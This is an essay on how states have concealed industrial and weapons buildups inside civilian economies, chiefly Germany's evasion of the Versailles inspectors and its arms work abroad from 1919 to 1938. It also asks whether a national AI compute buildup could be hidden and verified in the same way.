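# How states have hidden industrial and weapons buildups inside civilian economies, and whether an AI buildup could be hidden the same way

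## What it means to hide strategic capacity in a civilian economy

A state hides strategic capacity in its civilian economy when it builds up the means to shift the balance of power and lets outsiders take them for ordinary industry. Those means are facilities, equipment, people and know-how, whether or not they already produce weapons. Germany did this in the 1920s, while the Treaty of Versailles limited its army and its arms factories. The Soviet Union did it with Biopreparat, a biological weapons programme inside the pharmaceutical industry, and Iraq did it both before and after United Nations inspectors arrived in 1991. A government may hide a buildup because a treaty forbids the weapon, or because it fears that a rival who knew would attack first or start arming too. An artificial intelligence (AI) buildup might be hidden the same way, because the chips and buildings behind a commercial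 AI service could also serve a secret state project.

Civilian industry is useful for hiding strategic capacity because there is so much of it. Deliveries to an isolated arms works in a forest need an explanation, whereas a factory that makes dyes or tractors already has an ordinary reason for its deliveries, suppliers, wages and electricity use.

### Four things an outsider may not know

Secrecy of this kind is usually partial. A rival government or inspectorate may not know that a facility exists, how large it is, what it is for, or who uses it, and it can be quite sure of one of these but have no idea about another.

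People may know that a data centre, a building full of computers that do work for users elsewhere, exists without knowing how much computing it holds, what it is for or who uses it. A half-empty hall looks much the same from the road as a full one. Purpose is even harder to judge than size, because the same machines could be answering customers' questions or helping to design weapons. Knowing who owns the building doesn't reveal who uses it, since an army can rent capacity through an obscure company. Even knowing the user doesn't establish the purpose, because armies run hospitals and civilian institutes do weapons research under contract.

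An undeclared facility is a site that its owner has not reported even though a treaty or rule requires it. Outsiders may have had photographs of such a site for years without realising that it should have been declared. A country can also hide its total capacity, even from analysts who know every plant by name.

### How cover works

Most concealment of this sort relies on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on arms control and AI, notes that the same fermenter, a tank in which microbes grow, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A cover is the civilian purpose or organisation that gives outsiders an explanation for a facility, purchase or payment. A vaccine institute has an obvious reason to order large fermenters, so the invoice would not alarm someone who saw it.

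Industrial plant can count as hidden strategic capacity even if it makes no weapons. If the managers of a tractor line keep drawings and tooling for tanks in a locked store, the line is mobilisation capacity, meaning plant that makes civilian goods or stands idle in peacetime but is ready to make weapons on order. The time it needs to switch is its conversion time. A tractor line may need months because people have to move machines and learn new jobs, while a data centre may need only different software and instructions.

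A signature is an outward trace of an activity, such as power use, construction, purchases or heat, including the warm air that a data centre blows out all day. Dispersal means splitting one large activity among many smaller sites, as when a developer spreads one AI computation over ten data centres. This makes each site's signature smaller, but there are more sites to guard and more people have to know something about the activity. Cover leaves the signature in place but gives it an innocent explanation.

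### Telling uses apart, and the price of looking

How well a cover holds depends a good deal on the technology behind it. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, examines why in the context of arms control, meaning agreements between states to limit weapons. They observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, so calling a technology "dual-use" explains little. They therefore look at two properties that vary from one technology to another.

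One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions share a development and production process, where and how their owners deploy them, and how fast one can turn into the other. A slow conversion gives other states more time to notice it. Warships are easy to distinguish from merchant ships because they carry large guns and heavy armour, and shipyards build them by a different process. Military and civilian uses of biotechnology are hard to tell apart, partly because the agents are microscopic.

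The other property is integration, or how widely a technology is used across a state's armed forces and its civilian economy. Nuclear technology has low integration because it is expensive, has only a few important uses, and is mostly kept separate from other military and civilian activity. Aircraft have high integration, as do drones now that small commercial models have made them cheap.

When distinguishability is low, outsiders have to see more to tell whether a state is cheating, and when integration is high, they also learn more than they need for that purpose. An inspector checking that a civilian drone factory builds no armed drones also learns how many drones the country could build in a war, and perhaps how its best commercial power systems work. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligent AI, traces this idea to earlier work by Andrew Coe and Vaynman,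 who argued that the conflict between transparency and security is a main reason arms control treaties fail.

In the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections were valuable, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. Daley recounts that the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

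Put together, the two properties give four predictions:

| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Best prospects for agreement (long-range rockets after 1970) | Agreement possible, with intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) |
| **High integration** | Agreement possible, with monitoring from outside or limited inspection (warships, aircraft) | "Dead zone": states reject most forms of agreement (motor vehicles, drones, modern biotechnology) |

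Vaynman and Volpe checked these predictions against twenty-four weapon technologies. The most informative cases moved from one cell to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, the Soviets refused, and the talks collapsed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed to limits. Space technology moved in the opposite direction as satellites and spacecraft became more versatile and more widespread. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it, for example, can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between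 1978 and 1989.

Other things changed in those years, including the quality of American reconnaissance satellites and the balance of missile forces. Vaynman and Volpe respond by citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the new clarity to differences between the rockets themselves. This is decent evidence, but it comes from one technology and one pair of rivals.

The theory predicts what states will agree to, not how long they can keep a buildup hidden. Vaynman and Volpe also restricted their cases to weapons and weapon platforms. They left out components, such as microprocessors, and the means of production, which together make up most of what a state would hide in a civilian economy. They expect that most of these would be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but they don't count the absence of treaties as evidence for the theory, since states have had little to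 gain from limiting such things. The theory also depends on consent. A defeated state cannot refuse inspectors on the ground that they might learn too much, so Vaynman and Volpe treat several limits that victors imposed as neither supporting nor contradicting their theory.

Still, a cheating state in the dead zone seems to get both good cover and a respectable excuse for keeping inspectors out. An honest state would refuse them as well, so outsiders can infer almost nothing from a refusal.

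Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. In a later essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, they propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware. Daley is less sure that computing belongs in the dead zone. A cluster of thousands of AI chips is a physical site that needs power and cooling, but it may serve both commercial products and military programmes. An outsider therefore has a fair chance of learning that it exists and roughly how large it is, but a much poorer chance of learning what it is for and who uses it.

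### What each source of information can settle

Satellite and aerial images are best at showing that a facility exists. They also help show its size, at least from the outside, but they are weaker at showing its purpose. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, routinely uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan its visits. The same paper suggests using infrared images to spot the heat of a concealed data centre. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that remote sensing alone may not distinguish data centres from other underground construction. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, analysts can count the trucks on a bridge, but the count doesn't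 explain what the trucks are doing there.

Trade and financial records are better for estimating the size of a hidden buildup. If investigators know how many specialised machines the world's factories have made and can trace most of them to their owners, the remainder sets a rough ceiling on what anyone could have hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses this method to bound the size of the largest possible secret cluster of AI chips. Orders can also reveal an unknown site, and payments can lead past a front company to the real user. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using financial intelligence this way to find secret projects that rent chips or hire researchers. These records still leave the purpose of a purchase unclear, because the invoice for a fermenter is the same whatever the buyer plans to grow in it.

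Inspectors can often establish a facility's purpose, and sometimes its size and user, but only at places they know about and may enter. Philip Farley of the US State Department wrote in 1967, when governments were negotiating the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, that states could often find nuclear facilities by their own means, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection." Mobilisation capacity is hard to identify even with an inspection, because the tractor line really is making tractors on the day of the visit. The evidence of its military purpose is in the tooling store, if the inspectors think to open it, and otherwise in plans and in what people know.

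The last kind of source is agents, defectors and other informants. They can in principle settle all four unknowns, and they are often the only source for the purpose and the user. But one person has usually seen only one workshop or one set of accounts. A storeman may know what came in but not what it was for. The different kinds of source are therefore most useful in combination, as when a defector names a town, an analyst finds the building in old photographs, and an inspector asks to see the basement.

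### How likely is a leak?

Large secret programmes need many people, and this looks like their great weakness. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that each insider has a chance *p* of talking in a given year and that each decides independently of the others. The chance that one insider keeps quiet is 1 − *p*, the chance that all *N* of them do is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, and so

chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

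If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a leak within a year is about 63% with 10,000 insiders and about 95% with 30,000. Keeping the secret longer raises the risk in the same way as adding insiders, so 1,000 insiders over ten years also have about a 63% chance of a leak. With 100 insiders, the chance is about 1% a year.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 lies within the range of yearly rates that Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated from three exposed American scandals. His lowest value, about 4 in a million, comes from the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, and his highest, 2.45 in 10,000, from faulty forensic work at the FBI. That range is so wide that, in the formula above, its two ends give 10,000 insiders a 4% and a 91% chance of a leak within a year. (Grimes's own equation is slightly different and gives lower figures, 47% and 61% for the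 two examples with *p* at 1 in 10,000.) He concedes that a sample of exposed scandals may make leaks look too frequent, but he also counted the National Security Agency's entire staff as insiders, which pushes his estimate down. Only people who understand the secret can give it away, and a good cover keeps their number small, so *N* excludes workers such as a welder on the tractor line who has never heard of the tank drawings.

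The assumption that insiders leak independently is shakier. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* takes up an argument by the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members risk little and gain much by defecting. Those risks and rewards come largely from the state, and they change for everyone at once. A police state can frighten a whole workforce into silence, and the fall of a government can free all of them to talk in the same month. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a programme's 10,000 insiders all leak at Grimes's lowest rate or all leak at his highest. The chance of a leak within a year is then about 48%, while the formula gives 71% if it uses the average of the two rates. A year without a leak should also make the outsider suspect that the insiders are too frightened to talk, in which case the next year will probably be quiet too.

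Finally, Grimes assumes that a single leak exposes everything, but one of his own cases suggests otherwise. Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI between 1992 and 1997 about faulty forensic work. They had their own reasons to ignore him, and the scandal broke only in 1998. A foreign intelligence service also has reasons to discount a leak. Some of the people who bring it secrets want money or asylum, some invent their stories, and it can seldom check a story without a second source. The cover also provides an innocent explanation. If a defector reports that a vaccine plant makes anthrax, the plant's managers can show any visitor real vaccine.

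## Germany under the Versailles inspectors, 1919–1927

After the First World War, Germany had to keep its secrets from foreign officers who lived in the country and had the right to enter any factory. The Allies sent them to supervise the military clauses of the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed on 28 June 1919 and took effect on 10 January 1920. Their commission closed on 31 January 1927. The Allies captured many German records in the Second World War, so historians can compare what the inspectors reported with at least part of what the army was hiding.

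### What the treaty banned and what inspectors could do

The treaty limited the army to 100,000 volunteers in ten divisions and abolished the Great General Staff, the officers who had planned Germany's wars. It banned tanks, armoured cars, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft. Germany could keep fixed quantities of rifles, guns and ammunition and had to hand over the rest for destruction. Under Article 168, only factories that the Allies approved could make arms, and all other arms plants had to close within three months. Other clauses held the police to their 1913 numbers, with an allowance for population growth, and barred all clubs from military training.

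The French marshal Ferdinand Foch had also wanted the Allies to control German military spending, but the final treaty left this out. Germany used the gap to invest heavily in military research, according to Tanner (1992), a history of the disarmament clauses written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

The Allies set up separate commissions for the army, the navy and the air force. The largest was the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission under the French general Charles Nollet. It had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks, according to *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Tanner gives a lower figure of 291 officers. The inspectors could go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished, at German expense. Tanner reports that they carried out 33,381 inspections in thirty-nine and a half months,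 or about 28 a day.

"Control" was a misleading name because it came from the French *contrôle*, which means checking rather than commanding. The German government had to do the disarming itself. The inspectors received its lists of depots and factories, chose where it would surrender weapons, and watched the weapons being destroyed. If a German official refused to cooperate, the inspectors could only complain to the Conference of Ambassadors, a committee of Allied diplomats in Paris. Their mandate also covered only clauses with a deadline, which made up about half of the treaty's military conditions. The permanent bans on tanks, gas and military training in clubs had no deadline, so it was unclear who was supposed to supervise them.

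The inspectors also depended on German liaison officers to arrange their visits to barracks and factories. Some officers delayed visits by warning that a crowd might attack the inspectors. Others failed to turn up, which gave the man in charge of the site an excuse to refuse entry. The Allied naval inspectors were convinced that their liaison officers were helping to hide war material, and in January 1921 the inspectors reported that the destruction of this material was "almost at a standstill."

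Even so, Germany destroyed an enormous quantity of arms. By the spring of 1922, according to newspaper figures that Tanner cites, it had destroyed about 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and 35.7 million shells and mines. Nollet acknowledged that by 1923 the total destroyed exceeded everything Germany had owned when the war began.

### Hidden guns and converted factories

The Allies did not check German stocks during the fourteen months between the armistice and the treaty's entry into force, apart from some trial inspections from September 1919. In that time the army demobilised, hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into civilian hands, and the government claimed to have already destroyed large quantities. The inspectors asked for records of what Germany had owned at the armistice but never received satisfactory ones. Without that starting figure, they could not calculate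 the maximum that might still be hidden.

The inspectors therefore had to look for individual caches. In one plant in Saxony they found 600 hidden barrels for 105 mm guns. They also paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of any undeclared arms found, capped at 10,000 marks. The money came from funds that the German government had advanced for the inspectors' own allowances. Tanner repeats the commission's claim that it received 20 million denunciations. That would be roughly one for every three Germans, which is hard to believe, but evidently many people were willing to inform.

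The army's own figures are the best measure of what the inspectors missed. On 26 February 1927, less than a month after the commission closed, General Wilhelm Heye told the cabinet that the army had about 350,000 illegal rifles, 12,000 machine guns, 400 mine throwers, 600 light guns and 75 heavy guns. The army therefore had about one hidden rifle for every seventeen destroyed by 1922, and about one hidden machine gun for every nine destroyed. Heye did not give the weapons' age, so some may have been new or imported. He estimated that the ammunition would last for one day of battle.

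Factories were a harder problem than guns because much of the equipment was dual-use. General Morgan, a British member of the commission, asked whether a field kitchen or a lorry was war material, and whether an ingot of gun steel was a weapon before anyone had bored it. Chemical plants could turn nitrogen compounds into either fertiliser or explosives. General Francis Bingham, the British head of the armaments branch, had to rule on the difference between sporting and military rifles, although he admitted that "the machinery for manufacturing the two is practically the same."

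Applying Article 168 literally would have meant levelling much of German heavy industry. Allied engineers instead targeted specialised equipment, such as shell presses, gun lathes and powder plants, and let the owners convert the rest to civilian production. They found about twice as many arms facilities as the German authorities had reported. By 1924 they had inspected nearly 7,000 factories and cleared 6,920 of them to reopen. Bingham added that he could not promise the factories would stay out of arms production in a war.

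A cleared factory could thus still make arms for the army in a mobilisation if its owner kept the necessary machines and workers. Other owners put off conversion. In August 1921 the Allied military committee at Versailles, chaired by Foch, complained that they were delaying "under various pretexts," and unconverted factories were still on the list of German defaults four years later.

### Staff officers, policemen and labour troops

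The army kept its General Staff by dividing the work among offices with innocuous names. The most important was the Truppenamt, or Troop Office, which had sections for home defence, organisation, statistics and training. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, wanted a small, highly trained force that could expand quickly. The inspectors did not recognise the arrangement as a General Staff until 1923–24. It is debatable whether it broke the treaty. The historian Harold Gordon has argued that the Troop Office was legal and necessary, because even a small army needs someone to plan its operations.

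Hiding soldiers was easier because Germany had many armed associations. Many had formed in 1919, before the treaty took effect, to fight revolutionaries at home or Poles on the eastern border. The largest, the Orgesch, had an estimated 320,000 members in April 1921, with 240,000 rifles and 2,780 machine guns. During fighting in Upper Silesia that year, Seeckt supplied weapons to irregular units and had officers stand ready in civilian clothes. The army also kept men under its own direction as "labour" troops, known as the Black Reichswehr. Estimates of their number range from 20,000 to 80,000. Hidden troops could also turn against the government, which disbanded the Black Reichswehr in September 1923 after one of its officers, Major Buchrucker, tried to use it for a coup.

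The police were a more orderly military reserve. In 1920 the Allies let Germany raise its police strength to 150,000 but required it to dissolve the heavily armed security police. Many of these men joined another police force, where they served under former army officers, lived in barracks and took part in army manoeuvres. The police could serve as cover because any government needs a large force with small arms, especially one that has just faced several uprisings. In 1935 the army absorbed enough policemen to form three infantry divisions.

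These arrangements also led foreign observers to overestimate Germany's military strength. In February 1934 Marshal Pétain told the French government that Germany had 840,000 trained men, several times the size of its actual army. French assessments in those years counted members of the Nazi party's organisations as soldiers, although most had only weekend training and small arms.

### Flying clubs and the airline

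The treaty banned an air force but left Germany with thousands of trained pilots and a legitimate interest in civil flying. In 1920 wartime airmen founded a club, the Ring der Flieger. Seeckt brought 180 experienced pilots into the army in 1923, over the objections of its personnel office. From 1924 the defence ministry supported a company called Sportflug, whose ten flying schools helped serving and former officers stay in practice. The national airline, Lufthansa, tested new aircraft, and a commercial flying school affiliated with it apparently trained military pilots as well. The navy used its own company, Severa, to train six pilots and six observers a year.

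Gliding clubs widened the pool of recruits. From 1920, enthusiasts met every year to fly gliders on the Wasserkuppe, a hill in central Germany. Inspectors had little to object to in a club that taught teenagers to glide. This reserve was of limited use, though, because glider pilots still had to learn to manage an engine, navigate over long distances and fight.

Civil aviation was good cover because most of it was genuinely civilian. A pilot who flew mail to Königsberg gained the same experience whether or not he had a place in a secret squadron. Airlines and sport flyers also bought aeroplanes, which gave manufacturers a lawful reason to keep their designers and workshops.

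By the end of 1920, the air inspectors had found 57 unauthorised civilian aircraft, finished or under construction, in four factories. But the Allies judged that Germany had met the air terms by early 1922, and in May 1922 they replaced the aeronautical commission with a small committee that needed German permission for most of its inspections. The army organised its pilot training only in the mid-1920s, when hardly any inspectors were left to look for it. According to Burns and Urquidi, none of the air violations seemed alarming enough to draw an Allied protest in the 1920s.

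The results were modest. The army had 167 flying officers on its active list in November 1930. Burns and Urquidi cite the historian Francis Carsten's count of 70 military aircraft in 1931: 29 for reconnaissance, 15 fighters and 26 night bombers.

### What the inspectors reported

At first the Allies complained mainly about missed deadlines. After they threatened in May 1921 to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, disarmament sped up, and by August they could report that the army was down to 100,000 men and its declared stocks were at treaty levels. On 29 September 1922 they listed five areas in which Germany was still in default: the police, unconverted factories, surplus war material, records of armistice stocks, and laws on conscription and the arms trade.

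Inspections then largely stopped for most of two years, for reasons mostly unrelated to arms. The commission resumed with a general inspection on 8 September 1924. It made almost 800 visits in the first six weeks, and Tanner gives a total of more than 2,000 over five months. Inspectors found most of the 1922 defaults uncorrected, along with new violations. Germany had rebuilt the General Staff and was training men on short enlistments, so more people passed through the army than its fixed size suggested.

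Tanner also reports that Germany had complied in 95% of cases. The percentage is not very informative, because a missing inventory counts as much as a revived General Staff, which is a more serious violation.

In a note sent on 5 June 1925, the Allies listed thirteen violations, including several dozen specific charges, and warned that together they would let Germany rebuild "an army modelled on the principle of a nation in arms." The Allies published the commission's own, blunter report at the same time. *Arms in Germany* (1925), a short Reuters dispatch in the Auckland Star, summarised the report as accusing the Germans of obstruction and of deceiving the commission about military training for young people and secret stocks of arms.

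Germany replied in October with lists of what it had done, what it would finish by mid-November, and what it found difficult. Foch's committee accepted most of this and reported in November that three points remained: the General Staff, the strength of the police and the secret military associations. Inspectors later found that Germany was also modernising its eastern fortifications, which were still in dispute when the commission closed. The Allies wanted Germany to demolish 88 works, Germany offered 20, and they settled on 28 the day after the commission closed.

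### Why the Allies did not act on what they knew

The Allied governments largely agreed on the facts of German disarmament but disagreed about why it was late. At the San Remo conference in April 1920, the Italian and British prime ministers, Francesco Nitti and David Lloyd George, argued that Germany was too disordered to disarm on time. The French premier, Alexandre Millerand, thought the Germans were cheating. The choice between giving Germany more time and punishing it depended on which explanation was right, but a late delivery of guns was consistent with both.

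The commission could not agree on whether Germany was acting in good faith. In 1920 Bingham reported almost no definite violations, the fortifications branch thought German officials were stalling on purpose, and the head of the manpower branch believed the government was making an effort. When Foch's committee drafted a protest about German "bad faith," Lloyd George had the phrase changed to "lack of goodwill."

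The available punishments were also too drastic for most offences. Few governments wanted to invade a province over a cache of gun barrels. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, it was because Germany had fallen behind on war reparations. The Germans then refused to admit French or Belgian inspectors, and the British would not inspect without them, so only three visits took place that year. Burns and Urquidi date the start of the army's systematic evasion of the treaty to this period, when inspections had nearly stopped.

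The commission's internal politics also hindered its work. France held four of its nine votes and needed only one partner for a majority. In 1923 the Conference of Ambassadors required decisions to be unanimous, which gave Britain a veto. Tanner writes that the commission's work slowed considerably.

The Allies could also apply pressure without a new invasion, by prolonging their occupation of the Rhineland. Under the treaty they were due to leave its northern zone, around Cologne, in January 1925, but they stayed because Germany had defaulted on disarmament. Germany made its most serious concessions during this extended stay. But in October 1925 Germany and its western neighbours reached the Locarno agreements, which guaranteed their common borders, and the Allies wanted better relations more than they wanted to enforce the last few treaty clauses. They left the zone by the end of January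 1926 with three points unresolved, on which Germany made little progress for most of the year.

Morgan later said that the Allies gave up inspections in return for Locarno. Days before they agreed to withdraw the commission, the *Manchester Guardian* revealed secret German arms work in the Soviet Union. The report was accurate, and the Soviets later confirmed it, but the Allies took no action.

After 1927 the League of Nations could order an investigation in Germany by majority vote, but it never did. Foreign governments still learned a good deal from attachés, spies and published material. In a staff report on Germany in 1929, British officers noted that the defence ministry's telephone directory listed a "Generalstab" (general staff) section that was missing from the official army list. But such sources were not always much help in accusing Germany. When France prepared a dossier on German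 rearmament in 1933, the British War Office agreed with about 90% of it, but the foreign secretary, John Simon, argued that Britain could not offer its secret information as proof. He also feared that the accusation would wreck the disarmament talks in Geneva. Inspectors with a legal right to enter factories could at least have provided evidence that Britain could use openly.

### Weapons, capacity and knowledge

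People who call German disarmament a sham often don't distinguish between the weapons Germany had, its capacity to make more, and the knowledge its officers and engineers preserved.

The army had few weapons. In 1931 it had six medium and four light tanks, besides the 70 aircraft. In March 1933, two months after Hitler came to power, its commanders reported that it had enough ammunition for fourteen days of war with Poland. Since 1925 they had planned to mobilise 21 divisions, or about 300,000 men, but their own ordnance office considered this unrealistic because the army lacked the equipment, so they prepared for an emergency force of sixteen divisions. France alone kept more than 350,000 soldiers in Europe in 1929. When Hitler ordered the 21 divisions in late 1933, the army needed about eighteen months to reach 300,000 men.

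Capacity was larger but still well below what the army wanted. A secret German survey in 1928 found only three unauthorised firms making rifles, machine guns, artillery or ammunition. Current and planned cartridge production was below 100 million a month, while the Troop Office wanted 250 million.

Estimates of conversion time could also mislead. In 1931 the British military attaché in Berlin, Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, examined the army's dummy anti-tank guns, which had wooden barrels but steel carriages, shields and sights. He saw that soldiers could fit a real barrel quickly, and reasoned that if the army had secretly made real barrels, it could arm every unit within hours. But the army had few barrels, and expected to need another seven years to give each regiment six anti-tank guns.

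Knowledge survived the inspections best. Inspectors could order lathes destroyed, but the workers who had operated them kept their skills, and the 100,000 soldiers allowed by the treaty had years to study and train. Gustav Krupp, whose firm had been the country's main gunmaker, wrote in a 1941 article that the machines and tools were gone "but the men remained." Prosecutors quoted the article in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 10* (1947). By 1941 Krupp had good reason to exaggerate his foresight. Still, aircraft production rose from about 30 a month in 1933 to 425 in 1936, which would have been much harder without experienced designers and workers. Money and open political support also mattered, so the increase cannot be used to measure how much of the preparation was secret.

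### Did the commission fail?

The case against the commission rests mainly on what the army kept and later used. The historian John Wheeler-Bennett wrote that Seeckt had got around the disarmament clauses with "staggering success." Tanner gives less weight to the secret preparations than to their political setting. He thinks the resentment caused by foreign officers inspecting German factories eventually outweighed any gain in security. He also cites the German general Wilhelm Groener's complaint that the ban on conscription drove young men into paramilitary groups. Groener was arguing against the treaty, but the Allies never managed to dissolve those groups.

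Burns and Urquidi argue the opposite, that the Allies achieved their main aim because Germany could not have fought an aggressive war in the mid-1920s. British officers at the time agreed. General Milne, chief of the Imperial General Staff, judged in January 1930 that the German army was "not a menace to the peace of Europe." Burns and Urquidi also conclude from the captured documents that no important evasion escaped the inspectors, although they concede that people who violate treaties may avoid writing things down. This conclusion is too strong, because by their own account the Allies did not discover the army's dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1920s.

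The historian Berenice Carroll complicates both verdicts. She compared the army's mobilisation plans with its ordnance reports and found that rearmament did not speed up significantly after the inspectors left in 1927, which suggests that their presence had not been the main restraint. Carroll points to other restraints, including German law, the government's foreign policy, domestic opposition to rearmament, and the continuing risk of discovery and sanctions. The depression after 1929 also left little money for arms. But the inspectors' earlier work still mattered after they left. The army had to replace the millions of rifles and the arms machinery that they had seen destroyed, and it did not get the money and factory time to do so on a large scale until Hitler was in power.

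## German arms work abroad and its hidden financing, 1921–1938

The Allied inspectors could enter any factory in Germany, but their authority ended at the border. German firms and the armed forces therefore did some of the banned work in countries that the treaty did not restrict. Few of the weapons they made there reached the German army. They mainly wanted to keep designers, pilots and tank officers in practice, so that Germany would not have to start from nothing once it was free to rearm. They also had to find money without alerting the Allies or most of the German parliament. In 1923 the navy relied on one captain with a secret account, but by 1938 a shell company had signed for about 12 billion Reichsmarks of arms debt.

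### Krupp in Sweden

The Allies licensed Krupp to make only guns larger than 17 cm in calibre. By its count, the firm lost about 10,000 machines and other installations and more than 800,000 gauges and tools under the supervision of Allied inspectors. Gustav Krupp boasted in 1941 that he had duped the inspectors by making harmless goods such as milk cans and cash registers. But Krupp's gun designers wrote in an internal history, quoted by prosecutors in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, that inspectors and informers made even "the slightest deviation" from the rules impossible. The firm had to dismiss an official who had swapped the number on a barrel to save a good gun. The designers were writing for colleagues and had less reason to boast, so their version is probably nearer the truth, and it also explains why Krupp looked abroad.

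Under an agreement with the Swedish arms company Bofors, Krupp shared its knowledge of gun steel and licensed some of its artillery designs. In return, Bofors let Krupp employees into its works at any time. Bofors also took over contracts to supply guns to the Netherlands and Denmark, which Krupp could no longer fulfil, and Krupp passed on what it learned from those contracts to the German defence ministry. German officers came to watch firing trials. The arrangement ended in 1935, when Sweden barred foreign capital from its arms firms, and the Krupp staff went back to the design department in Essen. Historians usually trace the 88 mm anti-aircraft gun, one of Germany's best-known weapons of the Second World War, to Krupp designers who had worked at Bofors.

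Bofors provided good cover because it was a real arms company with customers, so test firings at its Swedish gun factory needed no special explanation.

Some design work stayed in Germany, where a drawing office was easier to hide than a shipyard. In January 1922 Krupp and the defence ministry made a "gentlemen's agreement" to keep developing guns of 17 cm and below. From July 1925 Krupp's designers worked in Berlin under the company name Koch und Kienzle. They returned to Essen at the end of 1927, after the inspectors had left.

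The total cost is hard to establish. Krupp told the armed forces in 1940 that keeping its workshops and gunmakers ready between 1918 and 1933 had cost it several hundred million marks. But the firm was asking for higher prices at the time, so it had a motive to exaggerate.

### Design offices in the Netherlands and Switzerland

The treaty banned all submarines, even commercial ones. In 1920 Krupp's Germania shipyard sold submarine blueprints to Japan, and its chief submarine designer went there to supervise construction. In 1922 German shipbuilders set up a Dutch company, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS, "engineering office for shipbuilding"). According to the navy's secret history, the company's purpose was to "keep together an efficient German submarine office" by working for foreign navies. A dummy firm in Germany, Mentor Bilanz, kept IvS in touch with naval headquarters.

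Two submarines went to Turkey before 1927, and foreign yards built others to IvS designs. The boat built at Cádiz in Spain was a prototype for a medium-sized submarine and helped train German technicians. It also had new torpedo tubes, designed to avoid the large air bubble that gave away a submarine's position when it fired. A Finnish yard built a 250-ton boat that became the model for Germany's first new class of small U-boats.

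Germany announced on 16 March 1935 that it would rearm, and the navy put its first submarine into service on 29 June. Others followed about every eight days, and twelve were in service with trained crews by 1 October. The navy's history credits the foreign work for this speed. An outline of another naval history, reproduced by the historical website PHDN from the 1945 Nuremberg transcript, also lists "preparation for rapid assembly" and a submarine school that had opened in 1932 disguised as a school for anti-submarine warfare. The navy had therefore begun work on the boats and crew training well before the announcement, and the conversion took longer than the three and a half months between the announcement and the first submarine.

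Rheinmetall, a gunmaker in Düsseldorf, did something similar in Switzerland, where it took control of an arms factory in Solothurn in 1929. The factory built prototypes from designs by Rheinmetall's German engineers, and the Austrian firm Steyr did much of the series production. Austria and Hungary bought one of the resulting weapons, a light machine gun whose design contributed to the MG 34, the German army's standard machine gun in 1939.

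### Factories and schools in the Soviet Union

Soviet Russia was also hostile to the postwar settlement, and it had plenty of room. General von Seeckt opened contacts with its leaders in 1919–20 and set up a secret office for Russian affairs, Special Group R. Germany and Soviet Russia restored normal relations in April 1922 with the Treaty of Rapallo. Most historians reject the claim, made in a HistoryNet article, that the treaty had a secret military annex. Hale (1989), in *German-Soviet Military Relations in the Era of Rapallo*, accepts that there was no annex but argues that the German army helped bring the treaty about. The military agreements came separately that summer.

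The first plan was to manufacture weapons in the Soviet Union. Industrialists were wary of investing in a socialist state. Hale reports that Krupp, Junkers and others took part in 1921 only with large financial guarantees from the army. The biggest venture was a Junkers aircraft factory at Fili, outside Moscow. It built about 150 aircraft in two years and lost a great deal of money because the Soviet government could afford so few of them. Junkers handed over the factory, and the Soviet designer Andrei Tupolev used it to build bombers that closely resembled Junkers designs. The Soviet Union probably gained more from Fili than Germany did.

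Training and testing were more successful. The army took over an airfield at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow, in 1925. It officially discharged the men it sent there, gave them false names, and reinstated them when they came home. Pilots disguised aircraft as mail planes. A customs office at the airfield kept shipments away from the usual border posts, where observers might have noticed them.

In *Sowing the Wind*, an article in War on the Rocks, the historian Ian Johnson counts nearly 1,000 Germans who lived at Lipetsk, including mechanics and engineers. According to HistoryNet, about 450 of them were airmen in training, or fewer than 60 a year. The school had 66 aircraft in 1929, including Dutch Fokker fighters from a batch of 50 that the army had ordered during the Ruhr crisis of 1923. Between 1929 and 1931, test pilots also flew the Arado 65 fighter, a Dornier bomber, and a Junkers dive-bomber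 that was a forerunner of the Stuka. Johnson writes that all seven German aircraft makers sent prototypes, while an article on Brewminate says one did not.

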